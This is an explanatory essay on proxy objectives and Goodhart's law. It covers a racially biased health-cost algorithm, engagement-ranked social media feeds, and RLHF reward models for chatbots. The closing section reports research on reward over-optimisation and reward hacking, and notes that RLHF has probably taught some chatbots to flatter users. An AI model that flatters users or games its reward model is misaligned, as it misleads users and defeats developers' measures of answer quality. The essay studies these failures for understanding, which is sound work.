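At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker. To see how much this affected selection, the team simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

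The software was close to unbiased when judged on cost. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their bills were lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this. Average spending was higher for Black patients ($8,442) than for white patients ($7,540) because Black patients were, on average, much sicker.

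Insured patients still have to get to the clinic and take time off work, and both are harder for poorer patients. Trust and discrimination probably matter too. The study cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. More of them took up preventive care when the doctor was also Black.

### Equal need, unequal labels

A simple formula shows how the error arises. Let N be the amount of care that a patient needs, A the fraction of it that the patient actually gets, and k the price of one unit of care. The expected cost C is then

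E[C | N, A] = k × N × A.

Two patients with the same need (N) have different expected costs if their access to care (A) differs. Suppose people in Easton live next to a clinic and get all the care they need, while people in Weston get 70 per cent of the care they need. Each town has five patients with the same range of needs, and a unit of care costs $1,000.

| Units of care needed | Cost in Easton | Cost in Weston |
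|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 8 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 6 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

A programme with four places should take two patients from each town. If it selects patients by cost, it takes three from Easton and one from Weston, and the last place goes to someone in Easton who needs 6 units instead of someone in Weston who needs 8.

This list assumes that the software predicts every cost perfectly, so a better model could not improve it. Nor could more data. A model with inputs X learns to predict

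E[C | X] = k × E[N × A | X],

and extra patients only bring its predictions closer to that quantity, which still has A in it. Leaving out race doesn't remove A either, because last year's spending is among the inputs. Someone who got little care last year will probably get little this year, and the model is right to predict a low cost.

The gap between spending and need was already in the insurance records before anyone trained a model on them. Nobody gamed this measure, whereas the boat in CoastRunners gamed its score by discovering the lagoon. The gap also appeared at ordinary scores, not just extreme ones, so none of Goodhart's variants is needed to explain it.

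### When more information makes the ranking worse

Extra inputs can even make a model worse at identifying medical need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict future cost, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The other had only the 128 that described the patient's current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more such patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

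Arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime, illustrate their explanation. Two people may have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where police catch a larger share of offenders. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on how people behave, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences than the other, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the address to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

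Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Leaving out an input makes predictions of the target more accurate if, given the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. They also show that extra inputs generally help when the label differs from the target only by independent random error. The usual advice to give a model every available input depends on that condition, and spending doesn't meet it because access to care differs systematically between groups.

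### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second "avoidable" cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what each model's top 3 per cent of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
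|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though a developer who looked only at the first three columns of figures might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

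Even the highest of these shares is far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation. The simulation used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, whereas a model has to predict this from the previous year's records. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures how unequal the original scores were, and a hospital that changed its label should expect a smaller improvement.

Doctors corrected little of the difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had picked the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

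The new label is also flawed, because it counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had encountered this problem in 2017 in their work on predicting strokes, which Thomas (2019) describes in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a future stroke. None of these causes strokes, but they all appear in the records of people who see doctors often, who are also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, a count of diagnoses also understates their needs, and the true gap in the hospital data was probably wider than the published one.

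### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) named the general problem in the title of a later paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that training on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce a bias and spread it widely, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide to auditing by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), draws a contrast with pulse oximeters that helps show why the spending model's bias was hard to detect. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light shone through the skin, and they are less accurate for Black patients, probably because their developers calibrated them mostly on white ones. They are designed to measure the right quantity, so anyone who compares their readings with a blood test can see the error. The spending model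 accurately predicted cost, which was the wrong quantity, so checking its predictions against actual costs for each race separately would not have revealed the bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that conventional tests of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure.

The *Playbook* reports that the wrong target is by far the more common of the two faults in the algorithms studied, and that it also occurs outside medicine. Banks want to know who is creditworthy but have data on income, and courts want to know who will commit crimes but have data on arrests and convictions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to radiology, where a model learns to predict the diagnosis a doctor made in the moment, while its developers want the judgement the doctor would reach on reflection.

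No standard check reveals such a mismatch, so the *Playbook* tells auditors to start by asking what decision the score informs and writing down what an ideal score would predict. In its worked example, the manager who uses the software can say only that it predicts "risk", so the auditor has to search the developer's promotional material to learn that "risk" means cost.

Some of the later work can be automated. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same data and reports that about 1,000 patients, 3 per cent of the total, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. Someone still has to propose the better label and record it before the method can select it.

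### What the developer and regulators did

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used the developer's data and does not show how many hospitals went on to use a different label, though the researchers hoped at the time to get the change into a future version of the product.

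The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive, telling him to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, later published a proposal that regulators check whether any algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. Regulators could do this using the scores and the patients' outcomes, so companies would not have to reveal how their models work.

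### When cost is the right label

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The company added that the score was "just one of many data elements", according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The first reply is correct, and for some purposes it is a complete defence. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to predict what its customers will cost, regardless of how ill they are. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) puts accurate risk quantification and fair pricing at the core of actuarial work. A hospital paid a fixed sum per patient also needs a cost forecast to plan its budget. In these uses, cost is both the label and the target, so the model that failed to rank patients by need would work well.

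The defence is weaker when the model is used to choose patients for a care programme, even if the hospital cares only about money. The programme can't save the cost of treatment that patients would need anyway. It saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs found more of these emergencies than the model trained on total cost. It also selected more Black patients. The second reply is that doctors also see other information, but the enrolment figures show that they corrected very little.

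Neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Some very ill people already have excellent care, and others may be too ill for extra appointments to help. A hospital with more eligible patients than places could estimate this gain by allocating some of the places by lottery and comparing how the winners and losers fare. That would take a year or more and cost far more than reading the insurance claims.

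## Watch time and clicks as the goal of recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts each person sees next. YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) train theirs mainly on engagement, meaning any user action a computer can log, such as clicking, watching, liking or replying. Like medical spending, engagement is something companies already record for everyone. But the people who make videos and posts learn what the recommender rewards and make more of it.

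### How a feed gets its order

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, reports that X has about 42 million daily users, who write some 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred. The recommendation system removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates and ranks them. Platforms depend on advertising, so they want to keep people entertained. That goal is too vague for a program to rank posts by, so it uses predicted engagement instead.

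The labels are the system's own logs of who liked or replied to which post. From these, a network learns to estimate how likely a given user is to take each action. A formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(watch the video) + …

Here P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses. In April 2023 Twitter's formula used ten such probabilities, including the probability that the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

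The weights a recommender gives to different kinds of engagement can matter more than its predictions of them. Twitter's published code counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*). Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. For an insult aimed at her favourite politician, the chances are 1 per cent and 2 per cent. If likes and replies count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.102 to the insult's 0.03. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the insult ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.15. The predictions are the same in both cases, so making them more accurate would not move the photo back above the insult.

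Platforms choose between versions of a ranking system with A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions and the company compares how much each group uses the platform. The system is therefore optimised twice, first in training to make accurate predictions, and then in testing to keep people coming back.

### YouTube's switch from clicks to minutes

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about views. According to Business Insider, which interviewed him, views surged when the team used machine learning to maximise clicks, but users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of spending time on long ones.

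Viewers click before they have seen any of the video, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of its title and thumbnail, which the uploader controls. In an August 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its features had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails". Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial Goodhart, because uploaders knew the proxy and had their own reasons to raise it.

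YouTube had by then begun to favour the videos that people went on to watch. Views fell about 20 per cent in a single day in March 2012, according to a version of the Goodrow interview on VideoNuze, a site about online video. In October the company extended the change to its search results and reported "less clicking, more watching".

Watch time was an improvement on clicks, because viewers keep watching after they have some idea of what the video is like. But a system that ranks by watch time can be expected to increase it, and that increase doesn't establish that viewers were better off. YouTube reasoned in its August post that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also mentioned revenue and noted that the average household still spent several hours a day on television. Watch time was therefore a proxy for both viewers' happiness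 and the company's growth. It is a good proxy for growth but a weaker one for happiness, since a person can watch for three hours and regret it afterwards.

YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate videos they have watched. Few people fill in surveys, so a platform that wants to rank by them has to train a model to predict the missing answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms do this, and that it can make users more likely to return. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are so scarce. (Chatbot developers collect a similar signal with thumbs-up buttons.)

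### Facebook and "meaningful" interactions

Facebook changed the measure it used to rank News Feed posts in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, explained in a post that month that the ranking had until then used signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. The new version would also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. A few months later, in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed*, Mosseri said the aim was to make the feed "less about consuming media in isolation".

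According to Fortune (2018), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the outset that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. He told investors that the remaining time would be more valuable and that people are willing to see ads to get to something they care about. So Facebook knowingly accepted a drop in one proxy to improve another that it thought was closer to what people wanted.

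But a program cannot easily measure whether a conversation is meaningful. It can count comments, and quarrels also produce many of them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement on both Facebook and Twitter. Their data were correlational, and they could not say how much the ranking contributed. In internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because the new ranking rewarded it.

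### What Twitter's ranking selected

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so researchers have to account for whom each person follows when they measure a ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

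The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
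| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after the tweet | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The team had predicted that the engagement ranking would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform that tests for returning users would end up pleasing them. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions, including happiness. They liked the engagement ranking's selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so choosing a ranking by time spent would conflict with readers' stated preferences on political tweets.

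The team also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated wishes, using whether the person had said yes, no or indifferent to each one. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Apparently, many people don't mind hostility when it is aimed at the other side. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

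This was a limited test of a survey-based feed, because the feed had only 20 tweets to draw from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The evidence for a difference between the two original feeds is stronger, and the results were similar when GPT-4 replaced the readers in judging the tweet authors' emotions and the tweets' politics.

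### Experiments on real feeds

A tweet that annoys someone for a minute may not affect her politics. The largest early experiments, which academics ran with Facebook's parent company Meta around the 2020 US election, found no lasting effect (reviewed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Switching users to a chronological feed, removing reshared posts and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources each failed to change affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of the other.

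One possible reason Meta's experiments found no change in opinions is that the algorithm had already had its effect. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They report the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) points out in a summary of the study that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. This explains Meta's result on polarisation less well, because polarisation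 on X didn't change whichever way people switched.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking itself. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, they used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension moved any post with at least four of them far down the feed. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, moving such posts up the feed made people 2.5 degrees colder. The team estimates that a 2-degree change equals about three years of rising polarisation in the United States.

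They found no significant effect on engagement, but with 727 participants, the experiment could have missed a real fall. Participants with the calmer feed reposted 0.46 per cent of posts, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent, against 4.96 per cent.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, most of them designed to promote posts that appeal across party lines or to add reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the team found no effect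 on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes people more hostile to each other. In the field experiments that did find an effect on polarisation, the change was about two points on a 100-point scale.

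### Whether engagement shows what people want

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say in surveys. Someone who says she wants long documentaries but watches cooking videos every night may simply like cooking videos, and it would be presumptuous for a platform to overrule her. On this view, engagement is a fair measure of what people want, and its critics are really objecting to other people's taste.

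Epstein and colleagues found some evidence for this and some against it. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring, and had a language model identify the values expressed in the posts available to those users. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. This means the ranking, on average, promoted posts that clashed with the values its users reported.

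People's likes and reposts, however, matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. Replies hardly correlated with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement, but the published formula weighted them heavily. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the defenders of engagement have a good case for likes but not for replies, and X could fix part of the problem by lowering the weight on replies, without surveying anyone. The engagement data came from only 149 participants, and the study did not test whether replies cause the mismatch between the ranking and people's values. In a second sample, the ranking was slightly in line with Republicans' values but still out of line with Democrats'.

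### A model of what the proxy leaves out

Watch time leaves out a lot that people care about, such as variety, accuracy and sleep. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such omissions make it harmful to optimise a proxy. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes that people value, and utility rises with each of them, but the proxy depends on only some. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

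Their first result is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the system would not have settled.

The main theorem gives a condition under which driving a neglected attribute to its floor is a disaster. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will then eventually push utility below any given value, provided the floor of a neglected attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for instance, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use,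 the resources needed per unit of it never drop towards zero, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

For example, a platform might have 10 units of its users' attention to divide between a, which it measures, and b, which it does not. Utility is √a + √b.

| Stage | a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units idle | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| The idle units go to a | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
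| The last 2 units move from b to a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At first the proxy works well, because raising a uses only idle units. Once those are gone, moving one unit from b to a gains 0.17 and loses 0.41. The measured score still rises, so a manager who watches only a sees steady progress from 2 to 8 to 10.

Even so, utility ends above where it began. The harm in this example is limited because b cannot fall below zero, where √b is also zero. With logarithms in place of square roots, utility starts at 1.39 and rises to 2.77 when a is 8 and b is 2. It then drops to about zero when b is 0.1 and to −4.6 when b is 0.001, and it keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero. The theorem's prediction for a real platform therefore depends heavily on how bad the neglected things can get.

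Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The recommender starts from a chronological or random feed and optimises the first two. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens when it optimises any other pair of attributes.

### Where real platforms differ

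Paul Christiano has a related worry about whole societies, but the theorem covers one system that pursues one fixed proxy to the end. YouTube and Facebook both changed their proxies after a few years. Their users can also leave, and advertisers and regulators complain, so neglected attributes probably have a floor well above catastrophe. (The floor may be lower for harm to people who don't use the platform, since they can't leave it.)

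Real platforms may also still have something like the idle units. On X, the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarisation while time on the site went up, which could not have happened if reducing polarisation always meant losing time on the site. The model also has a single person with a single utility function, whereas a platform has many users who disagree about what a good feed is.

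Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the system keep every attribute outside the proxy at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard, because nobody has a full list of those attributes. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always covers whatever currently matters most at the margin. In the example, the platform would stop at a = 8 and b = 2, where a unit of b is worth more than a unit of a, and make b the goal until both equal 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving the outcome as long as the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

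The second remedy, updating the metric over time, is roughly what YouTube did in 2012, when its engineers saw in their data that people were abandoning videos. It requires somebody to notice that something the metric leaves out has become scarce. A company's logs record abandoned videos but not the well-being of a community, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "extremely challenging" to measure.

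## Human approval as a reward for chatbots

Chatbot developers needed people's opinions because they couldn't use logs or tests to determine whether an explanation was clear or a cover letter was good. They paid people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in building chatbots, but it has probably also taught some of them to flatter their users.

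RLHF uses a reward model as a proxy for people's approval, and their approval as a proxy for the quality of an answer. The reward model may give high scores to answers that people would dislike, and people may like answers that are wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Picking is easier than scoring each answer out of ten, because two people who agree on the better answer may still give it different scores.

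The reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output a single number, r, for each answer. They train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 per cent. The person's choice serves as the label, and the loss is the same logarithmic one as for labelled photographs. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards the order that matches the person's choice.

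The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. It also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale. If half the raters love jokes and half hate them, the reward model learns to score an answer the same with or without the joke, which matches neither group's preference.

In the last step, the chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the reward model learned from answers typical of the starting model, and its scores become less reliable as the chatbot moves away from them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting, so that training maximises

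average reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the chatbot's behaviour has changed. If P(x) is the trained chatbot's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the starting model's, then

KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence is the average, over all the trained chatbot's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become since the start of training. Suppose the starting model praised the user's question in 10 per cent of its answers and the trained one does so in 50 per cent. If nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is 0.51. It would be 2.3 if the chatbot praised every question, and zero if its behaviour had not changed.

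### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers could find out how far they can safely optimise a chatbot against a reward model by asking people to judge its answers throughout training, but that takes an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model chose the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate these choices. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and used the gold model to check whether its answers had really improved.

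They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a drift penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Best-of-n involves no further training of the chatbot, and its divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

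- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast they wear off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the scores for n up to 60,000.

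The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

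Using a small reward model to choose from six answers already achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement. Choosing from 22,000 gives an answer no better than choosing from six, although the reward model's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and turns downward more gradually than the best-of-n curve. The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation pressure under both methods.

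One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from the gold model, whose scores the experiment treated as the truth, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for a single prompt vary much more than the averages do. Choosing from 30,000 answers, the reward model picked a remark about potholes. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it was wrong about the riddle too.

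As reward models grew in parameters, the gold score peaked higher and β shrank smoothly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

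If the reward model's errors had been independent and bell-shaped, as in the earlier regression example, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy but never fallen. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mostly due to extremal Goodhart, and give answer length as an example. If the longer answers in the training comparisons were always better, a reward model can learn that more length is always better, and the chatbot then writes very long answers even when people want short ones.

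### Later work on the curves

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they over-optimise as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. In the same paper, correcting for answer length did not cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the whole problem.

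Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

The problem can be compared to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. A developer who allows little drift misses good answers, however many comparisons there are, while one who allows more drift than log M supports gains nothing from the excess and risks over-optimising.

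Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak score, although log M without the root fitted about as well for their smallest reward models. If the formula holds, collecting more comparisons is a very slow way to improve a chatbot. Doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also used labels from a model, and they left a test with human judgements to future work.

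Collecting fresh comparisons may help more than adding more old ones. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer divides the same total distance d into k stages, and trains a new reward model on the chatbot's latest answers at each stage, the final score rises by β × d × log k. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Developers can also train several reward models and distrust an answer that only some of them score highly. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that this reduces over-optimisation, but according to the title of one of the papers they cite, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

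### When the drift penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the drift penalty protects against a bad reward model depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The paper treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

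Suppose a chatbot answers normally almost all the time, but once in every t answers it produces something that the reward model wrongly scores at t. This adds about 1 to its average reward, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how likely the starting model was to produce such an answer:

| How likely the starting model was to give an answer scoring t | KL cost if t = 10 | KL cost if t = 1,000 |
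|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 0.68 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the chatbot needs less and less KL divergence from the starting model to get the same extra reward as the errors become rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its answers need be no better than the starting model's, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

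If the tails are light and the error is independent of the true value, however, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. Gao's chatbots still got worse under heavy optimisation, which suggests that reward models' errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A chatbot that used the best text from the search in 1 per cent of its answers would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence by more than 13. Today's drift penalty is therefore probably safe from this particular failure, at least with reward models like these. Developers who switch to other sources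 of reward, such as profits, would need to check again for heavy tails or cap the reward. Even if the tails were heavy, training might never find the behaviour that exploits them, as with the earlier theorem about hackable rewards.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

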